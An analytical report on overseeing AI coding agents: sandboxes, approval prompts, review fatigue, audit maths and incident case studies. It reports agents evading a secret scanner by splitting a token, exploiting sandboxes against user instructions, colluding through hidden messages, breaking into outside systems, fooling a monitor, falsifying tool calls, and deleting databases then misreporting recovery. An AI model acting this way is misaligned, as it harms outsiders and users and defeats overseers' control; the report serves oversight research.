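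The program Caper runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves the state of an isolated container, then runs the command there with the network off. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read, and any attempt to connect elsewhere. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

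This resembles GoEX's idea of judging an action by its result, but here a model does the judging, and the agent must wait for the model to finish. In one case, a script that was supposed to check dependencies read a file of credentials and tried to reach the internet. Nobody could have known this from the command alone, which was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems. On 682 tasks with dangers such as leaked credentials and deleted data, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the best of the others. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and 35.3%. Each of these 102 tasks also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. Systems that relied on text tended to block both versions of a task or neither.

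The researchers designed the second set of tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. Each system ran each task only once. They tested Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier model, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper can undo a deletion inside the container, but it can't recall data sent to another machine, so it turns the network off. In the date-test example, it could therefore try the tests but not the push. A harmful script could also wait until after the trial, so Caper instructs its model not to treat a lack of visible effects as proof of safety.

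### What a sandbox prevents and what it costs

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits without having to judge the user's intentions or predict what a command will do. If the sandbox blocks access to the developer's cloud credentials, a script can't read them, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. With the network off, the script can't send files elsewhere either. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox with restricted network access is the only safe way to run an agent that may face a deliberate attack.

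A sandbox allows any action within those limits, whether the work is good or bad. An agent allowed to edit the project can ruin it, and one allowed to push to the company's repository can push faulty code. The agent in the invented session could have skipped the failing test in a perfectly secure sandbox. An agent with access to even one outside service can also leak data if that service lets people publish what they upload.

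Sandboxes also need maintenance. Anthropic's March post calls them safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine weakens the isolation. A developer who installs a package, tests against a shared database and deploys a website may need an exception for each. OpenAI recommends permitting specific extra folders and exact commands such as `cargo test`, because a rule that allows every `python` or `curl` command can remove the protection altogether. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, keeps lists of permitted and forbidden network destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

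Gates need similar upkeep. Claude Code's gate initially treats only the working directory and the repository's existing remotes as trusted, so a company has to describe its storage, domains and services or accept blocks on routine work. The descriptions are ordinary prose, which is easier to write than network rules, but a model has to interpret them. Claude Code can draft them from a project's files and recent commands.

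Claude Code can also use the gate to make a sandbox easier to maintain. A sandboxed command starts with no network access, and the agent lists the hosts it needs. The gate reviews the command and the list and, if it approves, opens those hosts for that command alone. Nobody has to keep a permanent list of exceptions, but the sandbox's network limits are only as reliable as the gate's decisions.

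## Does later review find what prompts miss?

Later review can find harm that an approval prompt would miss, because the reviewer sees whole sequences of actions and their results. But it isn't clear that later review avoids fatigue. People who review agents' code approve more of it as they gain experience, and large companies run so many sessions that models do nearly all the reading. No one seems to have published an experiment that plants faults in coding sessions and compares what auditors catch with what developers catch at the prompt. The evidence comes instead from code review, tests on other kinds of work and investigations of real incidents.

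### Code reviewers approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* has the most data on whether people keep checking agents' work closely. It covers pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project's main code. The researchers collected 11,429 reviews from public GitHub projects over about seven months in 2025. The reviews came from the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and Codex.

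Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Even in the latest tenth, when reviewers were most experienced, they approved fewer than half of the changes, and most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

The paper leaves unclear whether the latest tenth includes every reviewer or mainly the busiest ones, so part of the 14.5-point rise could come from a change in who was reviewing. A safer comparison splits each person's reviews into an early and a late period. On that measure, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the late period, and 28% approved less often.

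The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written pull requests and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, they approved 29.1% of the human-written ones, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents, so they had not become more lenient toward pull requests in general.

However, the agents' code may have improved. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and better code from agents would produce the same contrast with human-written work. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality. The fall in comments is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who reads just as carefully will have less to say about better code.

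A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is the best evidence against this explanation. If improving code were the whole reason, the date should have mattered more. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating their effects. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks.

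The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, though they didn't measure reading time. They favour habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals, but acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality and that the rise could be rational. Planting known faults in early and late pull requests would test that explanation better than counting approvals.

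### How an audit differs from code review

Reviewing a pull request is in some ways more like answering a large approval prompt than auditing a session. The reviewer must decide whether the work can proceed, often while a colleague waits. A backlog therefore creates pressure to approve, while an auditor is under less pressure.

An audit is also easier to neglect than an approval prompt, because an unread record doesn't stop work the way an unanswered prompt does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of respondents said they check traces or logs, but that doesn't show how closely they read them.

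An auditor also has to read the session record, which is much longer than the changed lines in a pull request. Mitchell and colleagues describe such records as dense, produced quickly and spread across components that can change or disappear. They add that the records can fail to answer even simple questions, such as why an agent chose a tool.

They also apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to agents. The more work a system does, the less practice its human supervisor gets, although the supervisor still has to step in when something goes wrong. Auditing at a quiet hour may help with fatigue, but it won't restore a skill the auditor has stopped using.

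### People who check a model's findings

Human auditors will often start with a model's labels or summary because the full records are too long. They then have to decide whether to accept the model's conclusions, which is another approval task.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 90 records of agents' runs with labels from automatic detectors already visible. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed every label in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this setup favours agreement. The labels may have been right, but a single confirmation gives little evidence that the reviewer checked each one.

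The same study shows why a high rate of agreement can mislead. One detector checked whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, and the human reviewer answered "no" in 75 of 81 cases. A program that always output "no" would have matched the reviewer 93% of the time. Corrected for chance, the detector's agreement with the reviewer was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured detection more directly, though on teaching videos. Experts checked a model's video ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the ratings with planted errors and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

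Noticing an error also rarely changed what the experts did. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without one. The catch rate of 44% is close to the 45.0% of unsafe requests that people refused with a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the result gives no reason to expect people to be much better at spotting errors once the work is finished.

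### Models that read every step

A model can read every session without getting bored. How well it reviews them depends partly on which parts of the record it receives and what it is instructed to check.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each case correctly by confirming the customer's identity, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility and then giving a refund or passing the case on. Another program then introduced a single fault, such as skipping the eligibility check. This produced 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, and it was known for certain which runs were faulty.

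| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| Larger model, request and final reply only | 61.3% | 33% |
| Larger model, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% |

The smaller model had the highest detection rate and was useless, because it flagged every clean run as well.

The result in the second row is also worse than it looks. A refund made without an eligibility check can produce exactly the same reply as a proper refund, so a model that sees only the reply cannot tell them apart. The model flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all 200 of these faults. This supports keeping the whole record, since the steps contained information missing from the reply.

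However, the step-by-step reviewer often missed false promises in the final reply. Of the four invented promises in the test, it flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A reviewer that concentrates on actions could also overlook an agent's false claim that "the tests pass". The model became worse at telling faulty runs from clean ones when Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply.

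These models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better. The test was also easier than a real audit, because each faulty run began with one planted change to a short, fixed script. A coding session may run for hours and contain many odd but harmless commands. Even with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that a model's detection rate depends heavily on how much checking it does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for errors planted in AI-written drafts. It caught none of them with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 faulty drafts.

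In another part of the study, the model chose how much to check. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). At a stated error rate of 5%, only 54% of the reviewers checked every line. They checked more when the stated rate was higher.

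A model may check less when it expects faults to be rare, even though it doesn't get tired. An audit team can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum amount of checking.

Researchers have also used models to search large collections of real sessions. *TraceDance* (2026) built tests of bad behaviour from 252,557 sessions of Claude Code and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. *Wink* (2026) looked for misbehaviour by coding agents in production and calibrated its model classifiers against human-labelled samples. Both identify recurring problems, which a search can do even if it misses many individual cases. Missing those cases would be a more serious failing in an audit.

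### What a random sample can find

Suppose an auditor reads a random 5% of sessions and has a 50% chance of spotting the fault in a bad one. If an agent deletes a database in one session, the auditor has only a 2.5% chance (0.05 × 0.5) of catching it.

An auditor is much more likely to catch a fault that recurs. If it affects 50 sessions, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 72% (1 − 0.975^50), but the auditor would find only 1.25 of the 50 on average. Random reading is therefore better for discovering a common fault than for finding everyone it affected.

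The 72% figure assumes that the auditor has an independent 50% chance of recognising the fault in each bad session they review. But faults of the same kind may look alike, so an auditor who misses the first might miss them all. If the auditor were equally likely to recognise every fault they reviewed or none of them, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 46%.

Fatigue would also reduce the chance of finding a fault. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the auditor spotted only that share of the faults in the sessions they read, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 would be about 29%.

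### What a screening model can find

A screening model can read every session and flag some for people to review. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. A model that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce 90 true flags and 999 false ones, so only about one in 12 flagged sessions would be bad.

Reading only the flagged sessions is still far better than reading sessions at random. At ten minutes each, people would need about 182 hours to read all 1,089 flagged sessions, which would include 90 of the 100 bad ones. The same number of sessions chosen at random would include about one bad session. The higher concentration of bad sessions might also keep readers more alert, since people refused bad requests more often in experiments where those were common, but nobody has shown that this carries over to audits.

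People reviewing the flagged sessions would still miss some of the faults. If they read every flagged session and spotted half of the bad ones, the whole process would find 45 of the 100 bad sessions. If they had time for only 50 flagged sessions, chosen at random, they would read about four bad ones and spot about two.

A second model could shorten the queue. If it kept 90% of the true flags and removed 95% of the false ones, people would have 81 true flags and about 50 false ones to read, which would take about 22 hours. This works only if the second model can detect the first model's mistakes.

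Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal at this scale. Mohammadi's step-by-step reviewer made no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of 3.6%, which would produce about 3,600 false flags in the example. Anyone choosing a screening model would need to test it on thousands of ordinary sessions as well as on planted faults.

### How laboratories review their own agents

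OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that checks on single actions can miss. The company was testing an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. A scanner blocked one of the model's attempts to recover other systems' private solutions because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable, but together they got around the scanner.

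In another case, a user told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which said to open a pull request on GitHub, and it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could open one.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. This gives the monitor the wider context that makes an audit valuable, but it acts early enough to prevent some of the harm. It can pause the work and alert the user, who must still judge correctly whether to continue.

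OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was low-severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It had also used observed failures to design its improvements, so replaying them is an easier test than using new ones.

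The label "low severity" also deserves some scepticism. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

People read only a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its internal monitoring that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions went to further review. It also reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read about one in every one to two million.

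Other models filter and summarise the 100,000 flagged transcripts before people read 50 of them. How many serious cases people find depends almost entirely on how well the models do this. If 100 of the flagged transcripts were serious and people chose 50 at random, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one. With a perfect filter, all 50 would be serious, but people would still miss the other 50 serious cases.

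These figures count flags and readings, so they don't show how many bad sessions the monitors missed. Anthropic's comparison of serious harm in manual and auto-mode sessions doesn't show this either, because it included only flagged sessions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how well the whole process, including the human reviewers, detects problems and how long it takes to review and fix them. Companies could measure detection by planting known faults.

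Stored transcripts also let a company search again after an earlier review failed. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which its models had affected outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found another incident from January.

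Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again. The first search had missed the January case because it didn't include the right transcripts, so reading the included ones more carefully would not have helped.

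In a separate case involving contractors' chats, a setting that turned off Anthropic's blocking filters also stopped the company from recording which chats were flagged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody could find those chats later without returning to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually ran a model over the messages people had sent, which it could do only because it had kept them.

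### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from records of such an incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

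The agents were supposed to work separately. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for others by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated this way. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, agents found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and then to run their own code there. About 700 agents joined the attack.

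The agents' reasoning also suggested a motive. Many believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended, and they hoped that data from Hugging Face would help them fool it. OpenAI's test didn't include this check. An approval prompt for one command would have shown neither the mistaken belief nor the hundreds of other agents involved. The record of a single session would also have been incomplete, so the investigators traced messages between the agents that wrote them and the agents that read them.

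The investigators also tested whether their record was complete enough. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of an intrusion. It later searched for mentions of the message board and supplied 1,196, including some from the first set. The investigators took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could also check one record against another to estimate how much is missing.

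Most of the transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

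The analysis agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that summarised this didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested the first agent might have exaggerated the problem. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

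The investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception by their AI assistants either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught any.

The records left other questions unanswered. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The investigators also didn't establish which cheating methods the agents used in their final submissions. Agents had falsified some recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

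Detailed records also didn't ensure that anyone noticed the problem early. Agents had gained administrator access to the package store by 26 June and were already leaving messages there. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. It replaced the store, which erased the old messages, and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating through the replacement.

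Explaining why the agents behaved this way would require more than transcripts. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training to collaborate might have made them follow one another's requests, but that question was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also couldn't test whether the main model involved would behave the same way under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples.

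## Which harms can wait for an audit?

A harmful action can wait for an audit if someone can undo it, the damage grows slowly, and the damage falls on the people who chose to run the agent. A bad edit to a project file usually meets all three conditions. A break-in at another organisation meets none of them, yet AI companies took weeks or months to discover several break-ins by their own models in 2026.

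| Action | Can someone undo it? | How fast does the damage grow? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a local file | Yes, if a saved version exists | Slowly, until someone builds on the edit | The developer |
| Force-push over a shared branch | Usually, if a copy of the old commits survives | Over hours, as colleagues work from the wrong version | The team |
| Deletion of a production database | Only from a backup the agent didn't also delete | At once, then for as long as the service is down | The company and its customers |
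| Leak of a secret key | No, though the owner can cancel the key | Possibly within minutes | The key's owner and anyone whose data it protects |
| Intrusion into someone else's system | Not by the developer | Unpredictably, and the owner may not know | Outsiders |

An action's row depends on what the command affects as well as the command itself. The same command can delete a database of test data or the only copy of a company's customer list.

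### What undo restores

Version control can restore any committed version of a file, but not uncommitted work or files that the project excludes, such as local settings. Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* lists a case in which one `git reset --hard` destroyed four hours of uncommitted code. A developer who commits everything before handing over a task limits this kind of loss to the agent's own work. After a force-push, the old commits often survive for some weeks on a colleague's machine, so the team can restore them if someone notices in time.

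A checkpoint can cover more or less than version control, depending on what the product saves. If it saves only the edits the agent makes with its editing tool, it misses files changed by shell commands. Replit, an online service whose agent builds and runs applications, saves more. According to its documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards every later change, including the user's edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. Undoing one bad action therefore also removes any good work that came after it, and the longer an audit takes, the more of that work may be lost.

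Snapshots are copies of a whole disk or database, usually made on a schedule. If the schedule is every midnight, a deletion at 5 p.m. can lose up to 17 hours of new data. Snapshots help only if the agent can't delete them. gentic.news, summarising a developer's safety guide, lists a case from April 2026 in which an agent in the Cursor code editor deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds.

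With delayed deletion, the system hides an item and erases it only after a waiting period, such as 30 days. This suits auditing because an auditor can reverse the deletion if they find it within that period. An auditor who finds it after six weeks can see what happened but can't restore the item. The shell command `rm`, which agents often use, normally bypasses the desktop's trash folder, so a developer can't assume that this protection exists.

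None of these methods can take back information that has left the machine. If an agent posts a password publicly and then deletes the post, anyone who copied the password will still have it after the project is restored to its earlier state.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted the production database during a code freeze he had declared, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. According to @IT, the deletion destroyed more than 1,200 records, and Lemkin had told the agent 11 times not to make changes.

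None of the accounts mentions an approval prompt from Replit's host program. Lemkin had tried to create one by instructing the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's (2025) description of his screenshots. Like the safety researcher's instruction about her inbox, this was only text. The case therefore shows what happens without an enforced prompt, but not whether Lemkin would have refused the agent's action if prompted.

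The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Either way, anyone who believed the agent would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. An auditor therefore needs to check the backups directly.

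The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated that explanation after the event. @IT reports that the agent had concluded that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix. That reasoning is more useful because a reviewer could turn it into a rule for later sessions, such as one that blocks commands to recreate tables in production.

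Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, instead announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. That separation would have prevented the loss whether or not anyone read a prompt, because an agent working on the development database could not have reached the production data. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode.

### The Cost Explorer outage

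Amazon and the press disagree about what caused a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

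Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage as entirely false. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both explanations of the December event could be correct, since an agent can carry out a destructive choice only if its permissions allow it.

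It is also unclear whether Kiro showed a prompt. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, but that this engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A source quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said the engineers let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The outage is an example of a prompt failing if someone approved the deletion, but it is not evidence of how well prompts work if the engineers had turned them off.

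According to the Financial Times, Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem. A record of the agent's actions probably added little to detection, because people tend to notice when a service stops working. If someone noticed quickly, repair took up most of the 13-hour outage, and even a very fast audit would not have shortened it much. The record could help explain why the engineer's role allowed the deletion.

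According to Amazon's explanation, a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. The company also introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which is a form of asking first, even though Amazon blamed permissions and not the lack of a check on the agent. But this review applies to access to an important system, which is requested much less often than an agent runs a command.

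### An erased home directory

Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, dates the third case to 8 December 2025. A Reddit user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. A copy of the post, Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the command that Claude later found in the log:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, is the user's home directory, which held the desktop, documents, downloads and stored passwords. @IT describes the data as unrecoverable.

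The post doesn't say whether Claude Code showed a prompt. In the Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, started by tamnd, one commenter pointed to the option that turns on bypass mode but gave no evidence that the user had chosen it. If a prompt appeared, the user had to notice two characters at the end of an otherwise sensible command. A prompt with the warning "this deletes your home directory" would have been much harder to miss.

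The log gave the user an explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog the next day, but it couldn't restore any files. The log was also at risk, because Claude Code normally keeps its session files in the home directory. A copy of the data on another disk would have limited the loss, and a sandbox that allowed access only to the repository would have prevented it.

An audit is supposed to make up for the first failure by preventing the next. According to gentic.news, Claude Code had already erased another user's home directory on 21 October 2025, also because of how the shell interprets `~`. That incident did not lead to a change that protected the Reddit user almost seven weeks later. Anthropic had released a sandbox on 20 October, but developers had to turn it on themselves.

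Other agents have since made similar mistakes. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorisation, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

The owners of the database, the cloud service and the laptop could see that something was missing. But an intrusion may leave everything running, so the harm can continue unnoticed until someone reads a log.

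On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions, a task that required only published statistics. When Australia's Medicare statistics portal refused some of its requests, the model got around the restriction. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

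OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address that researchers use to report vulnerabilities. On 15 September, Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed the information to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity.

OpenAI's review found the harm after 54 days, and Services Australia did not learn of it for another 30 days, a total delay of 84 days. The agency's delay matters more for the damage, because only the agency could change the credentials or check what the model had written to its server. An audit of actions on someone else's system therefore needs a deadline for telling the owner as well as one for reading the record.

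Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's monitoring had missed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

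OpenAI found the June intrusion only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search older records. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on this search, using its models to examine about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the review goes back to November 2025, so some delays could be much longer than 84 days.

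OpenAI now monitors models during training and raises an alarm if one misuses the internet. Kwon said this had let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This shows that much of the 84 days was avoidable, though one case can't establish how reliable the alarm is.

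### How Anthropic found its test intrusions

Most of Anthropic's delay also came before anyone was looking. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July the company had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

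The earliest of these incidents happened in April and was detected between 85 and 114 days later. The search that found it took two days. Anthropic already had the evidence and the means to search it, and needed only a reason to start. The search missed a January incident, which was discovered in August, at least six months after it happened. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

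A daily audit would still have been too slow for part of the damage. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python code. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed the package, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company. The model stole credentials from that company and used them to enter more of the company's systems. Reading the transcript that evening could have helped the company change its credentials sooner, but could not have prevented the theft.

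Faster review might have helped with other parts of the intrusions. Anthropic reports that the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a monitor to interrupt them. The July account of the Opus 4.7 incident mentioned access to several hundred rows of production data but no deletion. Anthropic's later assessment says the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A quick first audit can therefore detect an incident but understate its harm.

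Approval prompts were not a realistic alternative in these tests, where the models worked alone for hours. Anthropic believes that properly closing the internet connection would have been enough. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught them, and the gate from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A newer set of monitors that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that the internet was simulated. This form of review would therefore have missed the most worrying incident even with no delay.

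### When a prompt is worth the attention

A simple model can help decide which actions to leave for an audit. The loss from one harmful action is

L = I + hD + R,

where I is the immediate harm that nobody can reverse, h is the further harm per hour, D is the detection delay in hours, and R is the cost of repair. Everything is in hours of work, so that it can be compared with the time people spend on prompts.

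Suppose an agent leaks a key to a cloud account, the immediate harm is equivalent to five hours, each hour before discovery adds two more, and repair takes six. An alarm that goes off within an hour limits the loss to 13 hours (5 + 2 × 1 + 6). The loss is 43 hours if an overnight audit finds the leak after 16 hours, and 347 if a weekly audit finds it after 168.

If one approval prompt in 2,000 is for a harmful action and each takes ten seconds to answer, answering all 2,000 takes about 5.6 hours. If people refuse 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, they spend about 41 hours answering prompts for each one they stop (5.6 ÷ 0.136).

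The table below is for a team that will audit sessions either way and must decide whether to add approval prompts. Prompts would save 13.6% of the loss, because people approve the harmful action the other 86.4% of the time.

| Harmful action | Loss if it runs | Expected saving from prompts | Saving minus 5.6 hours of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad local edit | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | −5.5 hours |
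| Leaked key, found within an hour | 13 hours | 1.8 hours | −3.8 hours |
| Break-even case | 41 hours | 5.6 hours | 0 |
| Leaked key, found after a week | 347 hours | 47 hours | +42 hours |
| Database lost with no backup | 5,000 hours | 680 hours | +674 hours |

Prompts are a waste of time for edits that a developer can reverse in minutes. They are easily worth the attention when an agent is about to delete a database with no backup, even though people would approve the deletion more than six times out of seven. For the leaked key, prompts are worthwhile only if the team would take more than about 15 hours to find the leak.

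The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. With the 5% catch rate that testers had after 50 or more prompts, the loss would have to exceed 111 hours for prompts to be worthwhile. If the host program asked for approval only for risky actions, such as deletions outside the project, and one in 100 of those was harmful, the threshold would fall to about two hours. The calculation therefore supports a few prompts about dangerous actions rather than a prompt for every command.

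By contrast, an automated gate raises the threshold for using prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the gate had not already blocked. At that rate, adding 2,000 prompts to a gate would take about 975 hours of attention per extra harm stopped. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, but a team with a working gate should probably reserve prompts for commands that could cause very large losses.

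Hourly harm is rarely constant, either. A thief may copy everything within a minute of finding a key, and a faster audit after that prevents little further harm. Colleagues may ignore a faulty commit for two days and then build a release on it. A small company might also have to close if it lost one database, and the average can hide that risk.

The model's largest gap concerns who bears the losses. If OpenAI had counted only its own hours, L would have excluded the losses to Services Australia, and waiting for an audit would have seemed to risk little harm. A company using this model has to include the losses of outsiders, who had no chance to refuse the action and may have no access to the record. Those losses are hard to estimate beforehand, so it makes more sense to block unauthorised access to other people's systems than to rely on approval prompts or a later audit. A network restriction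 takes some work to set up, but it doesn't need anyone's attention each time the agent acts.

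## Can the record be trusted, and who may read it?

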